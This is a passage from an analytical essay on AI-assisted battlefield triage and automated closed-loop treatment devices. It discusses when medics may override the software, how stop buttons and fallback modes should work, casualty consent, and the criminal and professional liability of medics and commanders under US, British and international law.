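Another safeguard, against forged commands, could conflict with the medic's authority. Lee and colleagues warn that an enemy might imitate a medic's or commander's voice to change the order of casualties. They want the system to authenticate all incoming commands and to keep some priority rules that no received instruction can override. Those rules should block remote attempts to favour one side, but not a medic who has examined B and found the ranking wrong. The army could authenticate the medic's device before a mission, so that each override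 still takes one press.

### When only the drone has seen the casualty

ATRACT is meant for situations where the medic cannot safely reach the wounded. Suppose the drone classes D as severe and B as mild, and the medic is behind a wall 200 metres away. The medic can press "reject", but has no independent reason to do so. In the formula, c and f will be close together, and overriding good software will usually make the results worse. Under the Utah draft, this would hardly count as a meaningful review, because the medic has too little information to judge the output.

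Live video and raw sensor readings would give the medic evidence to assess. The medic should also be able to send the drone back for another look or ask a nearby soldier whether B is responding. The decision already depends partly on facts the drone may lack, such as how much blood remains and whether the medic can cross the open ground. The medic can have real control over where to go and what to risk, even while relying almost entirely on the drone to judge how severe the wounds are.

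Classing someone as expectant from the air is especially risky. A motionless casualty may be dead, unconscious or hiding from enemy fire, and a mistake may go unnoticed once rescuers stop coming. The system could show such a person as "not examined" and keep requesting another look. Only someone who has reached the casualty could then class them as expectant. This would sometimes send rescuers towards a person they could not save, so the medic would still have to weigh the danger of going.

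### Users with no medical training

The first person to help is often another soldier, who may have no view of their own about whether B is bleeding internally. Dstl suggests that delegating decisions to AI could allow faster care for larger groups, with an experienced medic's decision-making principles guiding other practitioners. An untrained helper could benefit greatly, because they might otherwise have to guess.

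Such a helper will catch few of the software's subtle errors. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time and the helper catches only 10 per cent of its errors, overrides will add more errors than they remove once the helper wrongly rejects more than about 1 per cent of the correct advice. The software would therefore do better to ask about things the helper can observe, such as whether the sensor is still attached, the casualty is breathing or blood is soaking through the dressing, and use the answers to revise its ranking. Asking whether the helper agrees with the ranking would do little good. The helper should still be able to stop when the advice is plainly absurd, such as an instruction to leave a talking casualty for dead, and to call a medic by radio if the link works.

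A system used in this way is advisory in name only, because the helper carries out the recommendation but nearly all of the medical judgement comes from the software. Developers should therefore test the system as if it were making the decision alone, with untrained users and with casualties whose sensors have failed. They should not rely on the helper to catch any remaining errors.

### Strong override or limited override?

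Supporters of a strong right to override stress what clinicians know about their patients. Mary Turner, president of the union National Nurses United, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that nurses must be able to reject predictions that conflict with their clinical knowledge. MeriTalk reported that Senator Ed Markey, who introduced the federal bill, complained that some nurses cannot override clinical software without permission. Their case is particularly strong in war, where sensors fail and the software may never have been tested on children or prisoners.

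The case for limiting overrides is that clinicians can make good software worse. In Everett's trial, the AI alone scored 87 per cent according to the paper's results section and 90 per cent according to its abstract. Either figure is at least as high as the score of each group of physicians using the AI, though the differences were not significant. If software is right about 98 per cent of adult soldiers with full readings, a medic who corrects half its errors but rejects 3 per cent of its correct advice lowers accuracy to 96 per cent, which adds about 19 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. If the same software is right about only 60 per cent of children, the same medic raises accuracy to 78 per cent.

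The rules for overriding should therefore vary with the patient, the available readings and the situation. For a child, or for anyone with missing readings, the display should invite the medic's own assessment and make overriding easy. For an adult with complete readings, in the kind of situation where the software has proved more accurate than medics, it could prompt the medic to confirm the override once more or quickly check the sensor. Only field trials can show whether this extra step would prevent more wrong rejections than correct ones.

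The medic beside the casualty should be able to change the order of treatment with one press, even if the system has performed excellently. A system that is accurate on average can still misjudge B if B's sensor has just come loose. An army can require medics to look at the recommendation before overriding it, and can train those who often reject good advice.

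## How should override work when a machine gives the treatment itself?

A button for rejecting advice is a poor model for overriding a closed-loop device. A recommendation has no effect on the casualty unless the medic acts on it, but a closed-loop device keeps giving blood, drugs or oxygen if the medic does nothing. The medic may be busy with someone else at the time, and switching the device off can itself do harm.

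### One casualty on a closed loop

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides a closed-loop device into a sensor, a control algorithm that compares the sensor's reading with a target, and an actuator, such as a pump or ventilator. The patient completes the loop because each treatment changes the next reading.

Rodgers, Berard and colleagues (2024), in *In Vivo Evaluation of Two Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers*, describe a US Army design that needs only one blood pressure reading a minute. Suppose it is treating B, the enemy soldier with abdominal bleeding, who is waiting for surgery. B's mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, is 45 mmHg. The target is 65, which is deliberately low because a higher pressure can dislodge clots. With invented readings, the steps are:

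1. The pump gives 100 ml of blood in the first minute, and B's pressure rises from 45 to 50. Each millilitre has raised it by 0.05 mmHg.
2. The controller aims for a rise of 6 mmHg a minute, so it sets the pump to 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120 ml a minute.
3. It updates its estimate after each reading. If the next 120 ml raised the pressure by only 4 mmHg, that reading alone would imply a new rate of 180 ml a minute.
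4. At 65 mmHg the pump stops, and it restarts if the pressure drops.

Limits apply throughout treatment. In the Army's experiments on pigs, for example, no animal received more than a litre of blood before the operator switched to a salt solution.

When B's measured response is weak, the controller gives more fluid. That is correct if B is still losing blood, but dangerous if the sensor is wrong or B's circulation cannot take any more.

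### Results in animals and hospitals

*In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller using whole blood* (Snider, Vega and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of an earlier version on 15 anaesthetised pigs. Three died while being bled, before the controller started. It brought the other 12 to the target in two minutes on average and held them there for two hours, mostly with salt solution. When the researchers bled the pigs again and gave salt solution alone, reaching the target took 4.3 minutes and a mean flow about 75 per cent higher. Some pigs stopped responding before they reached the target, but the controller kept infusing, and one pig's heart failed at a high flow rate. For two others, the researchers overrode the controller without stopping it, by lowering the target when pressure in the large veins rose too far.

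Rodgers and colleagues tested two controllers on five pigs each. The pigs' blood pressure was at most 5 mmHg below the target for 95 per cent of the hour with one controller and 96 per cent with the other. But the readings came from a catheter in an artery, which a medic in the field can rarely place. An ordinary cuff on the pig's tail gave no reading 28 per cent of the time and was within 10 mmHg of the true pressure only 55 per cent of the time. It failed most often at low pressures, when a bleeding casualty most needs it. A cuff on a human arm may do better.

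Little evidence exists on whether such a controller treats blood loss better than a clinician does. *Performance of closed-loop resuscitation of haemorrhagic shock* found that, in rats, two fluid controllers kept blood pressure in range 65 and 81 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a physician.

Vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels, can help when fluid no longer works. Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, compared ten controller settings on a mechanical model of the circulation. One aggressive setting scored best when the pressure started at 35 mmHg, but when it started at 55 mmHg, the same setting overshot the target by 21 per cent and scored worst. Cautious settings were more reliable overall, which matters for a device that may treat both a soldier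 in deep shock and one who is only slightly unwell.

The hospital evidence also concerns vasopressors. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled six randomised trials with 215 patients. Automation increased the share of time at target blood pressure by 34 percentage points and cut the share with pressure too low by 18. No trial found a significant difference in how long patients stayed in intensive care, and the effect on major complications was very uncertain. Most trials lasted only a few hours, with hospital staff nearby.

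Automatic oxygen control is closer to military use. Slides from the MHSRS describe a trial of 300 hospital patients at four sites, each treated for up to 72 hours. In HospiMedica's *AI System Stabilizes Oxygen Levels More Reliably Than Standard Care* (2026), lead investigator Adit Ginde says automation kept patients in the target oxygen range more consistently than manual adjustment. His team now plans tests in emergency transport. The US Air Force has also tested automated oxygen control for patients on ventilators, in a trial that Londergan (2024) in *Autonomous/Closed Loop Control for Combat Casualty Care* calls the first of its kind.

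Hospitals can already buy ventilators with a fully automated mode, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation Versus Conventional Ventilation*. But none of these military projects reports issuing a closed-loop device to medics.

### What the stop button should do

The right way to stop depends on the treatment.

| Treatment | Danger of simply switching off | What one press should do |
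|---|---|---|
| Blood or fluid | Pressure falls if the bleeding continues | Pause the pump and keep the line ready |
| Vasopressor | Pressure may drop suddenly | Hold the dose, then offer to reduce it in steps |
| Oxygen | Blood oxygen falls | Hold the current flow |
| Ventilator | A patient who cannot breathe dies within minutes | Continue at fixed settings |

Often the medic will want to correct the device without ending the treatment. Snider and colleagues describe hybrid controllers that let the user change the target or the output without stopping and resetting the device. For B, telling the device to aim for 60 or to give no more than another 200 ml may be a better override than switching it off.

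### A slipped sensor, minute by minute

Suppose B has reached 65 mmHg after 500 ml of blood, and the medic has gone to treat D. B's sensor then slips and reads 20 mmHg too low. For simplicity, suppose also that the controller continues to use a rise of 5 mmHg per 100 ml, which is correct for B at first.

| Minutes after the slip | Pressure displayed | True pressure | Total blood given |
|---|---|---|---|
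| 0 | 45 | 65 | 500 ml |
| 1 | 51 | 71 | 620 ml |
| 2 | 57 | 77 | 740 ml |
| 3 | 63 | 83 | 860 ml |
| 4 | 65 | 85 | 900 ml |
| 5 | 65 | 85 | 1,000 ml |

During the fourth minute the displayed pressure returns to the target and any low-pressure alarm stops, although B's true pressure is now 20 mmHg too high. A clot in the abdomen then breaks loose. The new bleeding would lower the pressure by 5 mmHg a minute, so the pump adds 100 ml to hold it steady. After five minutes B has used up the one-litre limit and is still bleeding.

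A medic who came back at minute four and looked only at the pressure would see nothing wrong. The sign of trouble is the dose, since the pump has just given 400 ml to a patient who had been stable. The dose matters even when the sensor works, because a device can hold B's pressure at 65 while B needs more and more blood to stay there, so the ordinary pressure alarm never sounds. The FDA warns of this and recommends that the screen show current and past doses.

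### Limits, fallback modes and alarms

The guidance suggests limits on the rate, on how fast the rate may change, and on the total dose, including what the body has not yet responded to. If B's pump could give only 200 ml in ten minutes without the medic's confirmation, it would have stopped after 100 seconds, with the true pressure at 75. But if B really were losing 100 ml a minute, the pump would replace only a fifth of the loss under the same limit, so a tight limit is safe only if the alarm brings somebody quickly.

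The device could also check a suspicious reading before acting on it. A drop of 20 mmHg within seconds, with no change in the pulse, suggests a loose sensor. Waiting 30 seconds for a second measurement would delay about 60 ml of blood, which would do little harm even if the drop were real.

When the device detects a fault it cannot resolve, it should enter a fallback mode, a safe state that lets the user take over. The FDA's example is a drug pump that loses its sensor and continues at a preset level while it alerts the user. Continuing this way suits a vasopressor but not rapid transfusion, because a pump stuck at 120 ml a minute would deliver 1.2 litres in ten minutes. A pause or a slow fixed rate is safer for blood.

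An alarm should name the casualty, the fault and what the device has done about it, such as "B: pressure sensor loose, blood paused, refit sensor". A general warning tone would leave the medic to find the problem. The display should always show whether the device is in automatic, fallback or manual mode, or the medic may assume it is still treating B when it has stopped.

The FDA recommends that the device report at handover how much it has given, how the vital signs have changed, why it left automatic mode and how to fix the problem. When the medic restarts it, the device should prompt the medic to enter any treatment given by hand. Otherwise B could receive 300 ml from the medic and a full litre from the pump, and the limit would still appear to have been kept.

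If a device's instructions rely on the user to notice danger and step in, the FDA recommends providing test results showing that users can do so. This is probably the most important recommendation for battlefield devices, because tests with a nurse watching one patient are weak evidence that a medic under fire could do the same. The guidance also suggests letting trainees experience automation failures in practice sessions.

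These recommendations are not binding, and the FDA still lists the September 2023 text as final. The text contains no specific advice on machine learning, though the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they trained a machine-learning controller and on which patients. It recommends following IEC 60601-1-10, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, or an equivalent method. The standard's first edition, IEC (2007), already covered adaptive and neural-network controllers, and amendments followed in 2013 and 2020.

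### One medic, four devices

Suppose each device needs a three-minute visit every 20 minutes on average. Four devices would take up only 60 per cent of one medic's time, but if the calls come at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one of the other three devices will call during any given visit. Jolting in a vehicle could set off several at once.

Each device must stay safe until a medic can respond to its alarm, and an army should test how long each can safely wait before deciding how many one medic may supervise. A shared screen could list the alarms by how soon each fault will cause harm. A disconnected ventilator would come before a paused blood pump, and both would come before a low battery with an hour left. Like the triage ranking, this order should ignore which side a patient is on.

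### Who may take the blood back?

Connecting the last unit of blood to B's pump is a triage decision, even if nobody calls it one. The controller works only towards B's target pressure, regardless of who else is bleeding. The one-litre cap that the researchers set before the pig experiments was also a rationing rule.

If the first patient connected always keeps the blood supply, the army's own soldiers will often benefit, because they are more likely to arrive already wearing sensors. Somebody must be able to move the blood to another patient, and that decision should take into account the harm of stopping a transfusion. Suppose B's chance of survival is 0.80 with the remaining blood and 0.50 if the transfusion stops now, while the blood would raise D's chance from 0.60 to 0.85. Moving it would lower B's chance by 0.30 and raise D's by only 0.25, so it should stay with B. If B had stabilised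 enough to have a 0.70 chance without it, moving it would lower B's chance by only 0.10, a net gain of 0.15 expected survivors.

The ICRC's reading of Article 12 would allow the second transfer to benefit the casualties as a group. The German doctors whom Seelig and colleagues interviewed had a stricter rule, based only on the patient's own prognosis. That rule would probably protect B in both cases, as would Gross's objection to abandoning an enemy already under treatment.

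The ICRC's approach is better for blood, because the stricter rule would let a patient who arrived early keep blood that could do much more good for someone else. But the loss to B is more certain than the estimated gain to D, so the medic should require a clear difference between them. The medic can check this decision by asking whether they would take the blood from D and give it to B if the two patients' figures were reversed.

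The decision belongs to the triage officer, or to the medic if there is no one else. A commander may decide how much blood each aid station receives, but not which patient loses it. Software could flag that D might benefit more, but it should not disconnect B automatically, since a slipped sensor could make B look stable enough to do without the blood. Once disconnected, B still needs monitoring, pain relief and whatever other fluid is available.

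Automation may make such choices rarer with oxygen. *Closed–loop oxygen control improves oxygenation in pediatric patients under high–flow nasal oxygen* found that a closed-loop device kept children's blood oxygen in the best range for longer than manual adjustment did, and used less oxygen.

### When no medic is present

Casualties may eventually travel without a medic. An article on autonomous medical evacuation in Combat & Casualty Care (2026) reports a demonstration of an optionally piloted Black Hawk helicopter.

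In the Air Force's oxygen trial, hospitals used the devices only on patients who consented, according to the Dayton Daily News. A casualty in shock often cannot consent, and emergency medicine then generally allows life-saving treatment unless staff know the patient has refused it. An army could ask its own soldiers for consent before they deploy, but not B or C. A device that required a stored consent form would exclude prisoners and local children, so the emergency rule has to cover everyone.

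| Who is with the casualty | Consent | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A medic | The medic asks, or relies on the emergency rule | The medic can change the target, set limits or take over |
| A helper, with a medic on the radio | The medic asks through a speaker, with translation if needed | The medic changes settings; the helper can pause fluids |
| An untrained helper alone | The helper asks and passes on any refusal | The helper can pause fluids or refit a sensor, but not raise a dose |
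| Nobody | Earlier consent, or the emergency rule | Preset limits apply; a conscious casualty can pause fluids |

Refusal is the hardest part to automate. B may wake up attached to an enemy machine and press "pause", and the device cannot distinguish an unwillingness to be treated from confusion caused by blood loss. It should pause, explain in B's language what it was doing, and call a medic. If no medic answers, it could offer to restart, but should not restart if B refuses again. Some confused patients would die, but the alternative is a machine that treats prisoners by force with nobody there to judge whether they understand.

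With nobody present, a device would also be safer if it could continue only the treatments that a medic had started. Oxygen could be an exception, because a modest flow is unlikely to do much harm in a short time. For blood and vasopressors, the restriction would prevent a loose sensor from triggering a treatment that nobody could stop. But it would also leave a casualty who began to bleed during the flight without a transfusion, so an army should drop the restriction if trials show that undetected bleeding is the greater danger.

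## When can a medic be punished for following or overriding the algorithm?

No well-known trial has concerned a medic who followed or overrode a triage algorithm, probably because few of these tools have reached aid stations. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, because armies deal with many minor offences without publishing a judgment. Without a known precedent, lawyers would have to apply rules written for ordinary medical mistakes, disobedience and war crimes.

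A bad triage decision could lead to professional, disciplinary or criminal proceedings. A professional case decides whether the medic may keep treating patients, a disciplinary case whether the medic breached a military duty, and a criminal case whether the medic is guilty of an offence over a death. American military law does not clearly separate disciplinary from criminal cases, because a court-martial can try every offence in this table.

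| US proceeding | What the case must show | State of mind | Who brings it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional review | Care below the accepted standard | Carelessness is enough | Military medical authorities or a licensing board | Loss of permission to practise |
| Dereliction of duty | The medic had a duty and failed to perform it | Neglect or intent, by someone who knew or should have known of the duty | Commanders | If someone dies, 18 months for neglect and 2 years if wilful |
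| Disobeying a superior officer | A lawful order, given to the medic personally | Intentional defiance | Commanders | 5 years, or death in time of war |
| Negligent homicide | An unlawful killing that harms discipline or the forces' reputation | Simple negligence | Commanders | 3 years |
| Involuntary manslaughter | An unlawful killing, by someone with a legal duty to act if the fault was an omission | Disregard for foreseeable consequences | Independent military prosecutors | 10 years |
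| War crime of wilful killing | The killing of a protected person in a war between states | Intent, and awareness of the facts that gave protection | Military or federal prosecutors | Life imprisonment or death |

The dereliction and disobedience rows are based on a version of the Manual for Courts-Martial that the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice published with drafting notes from 2017. The 2024 edition may set different limits. The figure for negligent homicide comes from the Bilecki Law Group, a firm that defends service members.

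Negligent homicide is the most worrying of these offences for an honest medic, because it requires only simple negligence. My Military Lawyers' *UCMJ Article 134* defines this as a lack of the care that a reasonably careful person would have taken. In *United States v. Kick*, a soldier argued that some civilian jurisdictions required more serious negligence for a homicide conviction, but the military appeal court upheld the conviction.

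British law is more lenient about a single careless death. A medic whose negligence kills someone commits manslaughter only if the negligence is gross, and Britain has no general offence of homicide by simple negligence. Under the Armed Forces Act 2006, a medic can still be imprisoned for up to two years for performing a duty negligently and up to ten for disobeying a lawful command. The General Medical Council brings professional cases against doctors, and a separate tribunal decides whether they are fit to practise. Many medics in both armies are neither doctors nor nurses, so their main professional risk is that the army stops them treating patients.

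### What counts as reasonable care?

English courts judge a doctor's conduct by whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept it, provided that opinion has a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies this test to software. The cases Berz discusses are about compensation, but a professional tribunal would face much the same question about reasonable practice.

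Berz argues that doctors have a duty to follow software only if it is lawful to use and suits the patient, a body such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced its answer. Being more accurate on average does not by itself create the duty. If the duty does arise, a doctor who departs from the advice needs a reasoned explanation rather than a vague unease. Berz is proposing how courts should develop the law, so a medic can't yet rely on this argument.

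APPRAISE-HRI, the US Army's bleeding app, would satisfy these conditions more easily for D, an American soldier, than for C, a child who falls outside both its stated purpose and the group it was tested on. A medic would have a good explanation for disregarding its reading for C, but would need to justify relying on it. At an aid station with no laboratory, the lack of anything better might be a sound justification.

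### Following bad advice

Suppose B, the enemy soldier with abdominal bleeding, arrives without a monitor. The software fills in average readings and ranks D first, and B dies waiting. If the medic had forty casualties and never got near B, there is little to punish the medic for. But if the medic stood beside B, saw B's pale, sweating skin, and sent D only because D was at the top of the screen, a prosecutor could allege negligent dereliction or even negligent homicide.

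Much depends on what the army taught the medic. Berz thinks relying on a device becomes harder to justify when a doctor uses it outside its intended scope or on groups it has not been tested on. But a medic can only allow for such limits if someone has explained them. The American manual also exempts ineptitude from dereliction, giving the example of a recruit who tries earnestly at rifle training and still fails to qualify. A medic who tried hard to learn the software and still misread the display would have a similar defence.

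Proving that the decision killed B would be difficult. In the running example, 20 of every 100 casualties like B die even with prompt surgery, and 70 die if surgery is delayed. If prompt surgery never kills anyone who would have survived the wait, the delay caused 50 of those 70 deaths, or 71 per cent. That might satisfy a civil court, which needs only a probability above one half, but it falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor would need evidence about B's own wound, or might argue that the delay shortened B's life. Otherwise the likelier charge is dereliction without a resulting death, which carries a maximum sentence of three months if the medic was negligent.

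### Overriding good advice

Now suppose the software correctly ranks B first, but B is talking and D can hardly breathe. The medic sends D to surgery, and B dies of bleeding that nobody could see. The decision was wrong but may well have been reasonable. A court should judge it by what the medic could observe at the time. A short voice note, such as "D struggling to breathe, B alert", would be valuable evidence.

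The medic's reason for the override can matter more than the result. If the medic sent D first because D was a comrade, the same choice would be a deliberate breach of Article 12. The American manual accepts that a treaty can create a military duty, so a prosecutor could charge wilful dereliction.

If a general order requires medics to follow the ranking, a medic who overrides it in a way the order does not permit could face up to two years' confinement, even if the patient lives. Under the manual, regulations that only supply guidelines may not be enforceable in this way, so an army that wants medics to use their judgement should issue the ranking as guidance.

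Berz argues that a civil court may draw conclusions against whoever controlled the relevant information and failed to keep it, which would often be the army or the manufacturer. But in a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove its case, so a missing record would more often help the medic.

### Why an honest mistake is not a grave breach

Vollmar warns in *Military Medicine in War*, part of a US Army textbook, that medical staff who disobey the Geneva Conventions are personally liable to punishment. But most breaches are not war crimes. The ICRC quotes a tribunal's view that, to be a war crime, a violation must break a rule protecting important values and have grave consequences for the victim, so a soldier who takes a civilian's loaf of bread has not committed one. Making a lightly wounded prisoner wait an extra hour because he fought for the enemy would break Article 12 but probably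 would not be a war crime either.

Grave breaches are the most serious violations of the Geneva Conventions, and states must prosecute suspects or hand them over to another state for trial. They include wilful killing and wilfully causing great suffering or serious injury. The ICRC's *Wilful killing* traces the crime of wilful killing to Article 50 of the First Convention and matching articles in the other three. Under the International Criminal Court's definition, in *Article 8 War crimes*, the accused must have killed a protected person in a war between states and known the facts that gave the person protection. The accused need not know the victim's nationality, according to the Case Matrix Network, a legal database. Knowing that B belonged to the enemy would be enough.

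The accused must also have meant to engage in the conduct that caused the death. A medic who puts D first does so on purpose, even when a slipped sensor has made B look stable. But an honest mistake, even a careless one, is not wilful killing, because the medic neither wants B to die nor knows that B will die as a result.

The medic's legal position changes if the medic knows that the software ranks B last because B is an enemy. Leaving B to bleed beside an empty operating table because of that ranking would be the clearest crime. Giving the table to A, who has a light wound, would be nearly as clear a crime, since no medical reason could explain it. Withholding morphine from a dying prisoner on the same basis, when there is plenty, could amount to wilfully causing great suffering, even if it did not hasten death.

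Giving the place to D is much harder to classify, because D needs surgery too and B has a 30 per cent chance of surviving the delay. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read its rules as requiring near-certainty that death will follow, unless the accused wanted the victim to die. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted some forms of recklessness. A medic who knowingly put D first because of B's side might be guilty of wilful killing under the tribunal's approach but not the Court's. Either way, the choice breaks Article 12 and could be wilful dereliction in an American court-martial.

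Leaving someone untreated is an omission, and the court's statute has no general rule on omissions. The Case Matrix Network quotes the legal scholar Michael Cottier, who explains that the negotiators could not agree on a rule but did not mean to exclude crimes by omission. Cottier thinks that withholding care from wounded adversaries could be the related war crime of killing or wounding people who are out of the fight, if the aim is death or injury. A court could infer that aim when death was the foreseeable result. This inference would be dangerous in triage if courts made it too readily, because a medic foresees that some patients will die whatever order is chosen. A court should also need evidence that the medic had no medical reason for the choice.

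### How close is the Velpke children's home?

In 1946 a British military court in Brunswick tried eight people on a charge of killing by wilful neglect at a home for the babies of Polish forced workers. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Heinrich Gerike and Seven Others* (1948) describes the home as a corrugated iron hut in the German village of Velpke, with no running water or means of treating illness. The authorities took babies from their mothers so the women could work on farms. More than 80 of the babies died in six months.

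The court sentenced Heinrich Gerike, the Nazi official who set up the home, and Georg Hessling, its administrator, to death. The matron, Valentina Bilien, received 15 years. Richard Demmerich, a local doctor, received 10, although nobody had officially told him to look after the babies. He began treating them in September 1944, but later saw only those the matron brought to him and visited the home only to sign death certificates. He said his large practice left him no time to visit the babies or write letters of protest. The court acquitted the village's mayor and its leading Nazi, who both knew of the conditions but had never taken over the babies' care.

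A companion trial over a similar home at Rühen ended in death sentences for a nurse and for Hans Korbel, the doctor in charge of the children's health. An official statement carried by CBS News put the deaths there at 350 to 400.

Both trials show that courts can convict medical staff for what they failed to do, and that being busy is not always an excuse. But the cases differ greatly from a medic's choice between B and D. The doctors at these homes had months to see what was happening, and they were not giving one dying patient's place to another who needed it as badly. The trials would be more comparable to a case where an aid station's software ranked prisoners last every day and a medic in charge of them saw them dying but changed nothing.

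Their legal value is also limited. No judge advocate summed up the Velpke case, so the Commission had to reconstruct the law behind the verdicts from counsel's arguments. In the Rühen case, the prosecutor argued that either premeditated or "wicked" neglect of helpless children was a war crime, and the court's legal adviser agreed. The "wicked" neglect standard resembles manslaughter and may be lower than today's standard for wilful killing.

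Evidence of motive could help show that neglect was intentional. One Velpke defendant had remarked that the children were as well dead because they would grow up to be Germany's enemies, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Starved to Death* (1946). A medic's message approving of a setting that ranked prisoners last would be similarly damaging.

### Orders to follow the software

If a medic follows a lawful order to use the ranking as a default, and B dies because of a fault nobody could see, the order normally protects the medic from punishment. An unlawful order can also protect the medic. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) sets out the American rule that obedience is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

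The defence of superior orders would probably cover a medic who obeyed an order to follow software with a hidden weight of 1.2 in favour of the medic's own side. It would not cover an order to treat all enemy wounded last, since any trained medic should recognise that as unlawful. An order to follow the ranking whatever the medic sees is less obviously unlawful, at least until a patient ranked low is visibly bleeding to death. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders but not to search every order for legal problems. It also limits this duty when a subordinate is not competent to judge whether an order breaks the rules, as would be true of most medics faced with a model's code.

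The *Rome Statute*, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, has a similar defence in Article 33. The accused must have been legally obliged to obey the order, must not have known that it was unlawful, and must show that it was not manifestly unlawful. The defence is never available for genocide or crimes against humanity.

The court first considered this article in its judgment against Al Hassan, a member of an armed group that had ruled Timbuktu. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, the German foreign ministry lawyer Fin-Jasper Langmack criticises the judges for denying the defence to people who assist a crime rather than commit it. On the judges' reading, a medic who left B untreated on orders could raise the defence, but a driver ordered to help by leaving B off the ambulance could not. Langmack is right that this makes little sense, because the driver is even less likely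 to know why B was last.

The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court. Britain has, but British courts recognise no general defence of superior orders, so a British medic tried in one would have to argue that following the order was reasonable or that they lacked the intention the offence requires.

Medical staff have used the defence of superior orders for much worse conduct. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hadamar Trial* (1947) concerns seven staff at a German sanatorium who took part in killing hundreds of patients by injection. An American military commission convicted them all despite their plea of superior orders.

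### Refusing an order

Under the American manual, a medic who disobeys an order to follow the ranking does so at their own risk, and a military judge decides afterwards whether the order was lawful. Conscience does not excuse disobeying a lawful order, so the medic must show that the order was unlawful, for instance because it required treating patients in a sequence that Article 12 forbids.

Article 10 of the second *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977) gives some support to a medic who refuses an order, because it bans compelling medical workers to act against medical ethics. The ICRC considers this ban customary law that binds the United States. According to Vollmar's textbook, American medical staff have a right to give care in line with medical ethics. An order that violates a binding rule protecting patients is not lawful, and refusing it is no offence.

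Gillard (2026) explains in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* that the related ban on punishing people for ethical medical work covers prosecution, withdrawal of a licence, intimidation and harassment, and that it protects helpers with no medical training. The ban would protect a medic who treated B first for medical reasons, but not one who treated B carelessly.

States do not always respect the rule. Gillard cites reports that Ethiopian federal soldiers beat medical workers for treating enemy fighters. A log showing which medic moved an enemy soldier up the list could expose that medic to the same treatment, which is a good reason to restrict access to the log.

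These rules can still make it legally riskier for a medic to refuse an order than to obey one. A medic who obeys an unlawful order in the honest and reasonable belief that it is lawful has a defence, but one who refuses a lawful order in the equally honest belief that it is unlawful may have none. If B's sensor turns out to have been working and the ranking correct, a medic who refused to follow it could be court-martialled. An army could reduce this risk by stating in its orders that a medic beside the casualty may depart from the ranking for any medical reason given in good faith.

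### Does the medic take the blame for other people's faults?

When B dies, investigators can find the medic who accepted the ranking more easily than the engineer who filled in missing readings with averages or the officer who bought software that nobody had tested on prisoners. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) use the term "liability sinks" for clinicians who absorb the liability for a system they did not design and can't inspect, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine.

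American researchers describe a similar bind in a brief in JAMA Health Forum. Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* reports that doctors are increasingly expected to use AI to reduce errors, although suitable laws are not yet in place. Medical Economics calls this a "no-win" position. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) gives the example of a young man whom an algorithm classes as healthy because it never considered his family's history of early cardiac deaths. He goes home and dies six weeks later. A civilian doctor could have asked about his family, but a medic with a minute for each casualty has far less chance to discover what the software left out.

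The case for keeping medics liable is that they are often the only people who can catch an error. If medics could never be punished for following the software, they would have no legal reason to look up from the screen while B turned pale. This argument holds for faults a medic could notice. Suppose that of ten wrong rankings, four involve a loose sensor or obvious bleeding, and six come from hidden weights or poor training data. The threat of punishment might help a medic catch the first four but not the other six.

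Even for the four, fear of punishment may not make people check more carefully. The trauma clinicians worried about ignoring advice, so fear may instead lead a medic to follow a bad ranking. Liability encourages checking only if carelessly accepting a ranking is as risky for the medic as carelessly rejecting one.

In principle, the negligence test already gives the right result, because a reasonably careful medic can't notice an invisible fault. But investigators who know that B was bleeding may think the signs were more obvious than they were at the time. The British requirement of gross negligence tolerates more of these errors than the American offence of negligent homicide, and it suits decisions made in seconds much better. American commanders could approximate the British standard without changing the law by reserving homicide charges for reckless or deliberate conduct and handling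 ordinary mistakes through retraining or professional review. Before charging anyone, they should also have someone independent of the manufacturer examine the sensor data and the software, so that the investigation covers more than the medic's decision.

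## What do commanders and states answer for?

Commanders and officials make many of the decisions that determine a casualty's place in the queue, often long before anyone is wounded. Medics don't choose which triage program the army buys and may never see its weights.

| Decision | Who would usually take it | How it could cost a life |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the system | Defence ministry | Nobody asks how it performs on bullet wounds |
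| Approving its objective and weights | Ministry or senior medical officer, with legal advice | It favours the army's own soldiers |
| Allowing its use on untested groups | Senior medical commander | A model built for adults scores C, the six-year-old |
| Training | Medical command | Medics do not know that the program replaces missing readings with averages |
| Staffing | Operational commander | One medic with forty casualties cannot check the list |
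| Stopping it after warnings | Anyone with the power to do so | A known fault continues |

Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* lists combat triage among the possible uses of military AI. Boutin argues that harm from such systems can always be traced to human choices, such as deploying a system without verifying that it is reliable, and that commanders, officials and developers increasingly have more influence on the outcome than the operator does.

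### Failing to stop a crime

A commander can be criminally liable for ordering a crime or for failing to prevent or punish one, according to the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*. Lawyers call the second kind of liability command responsibility. Article 86 of Protocol I and Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* word it differently, but both require control, knowledge and a failure to act.

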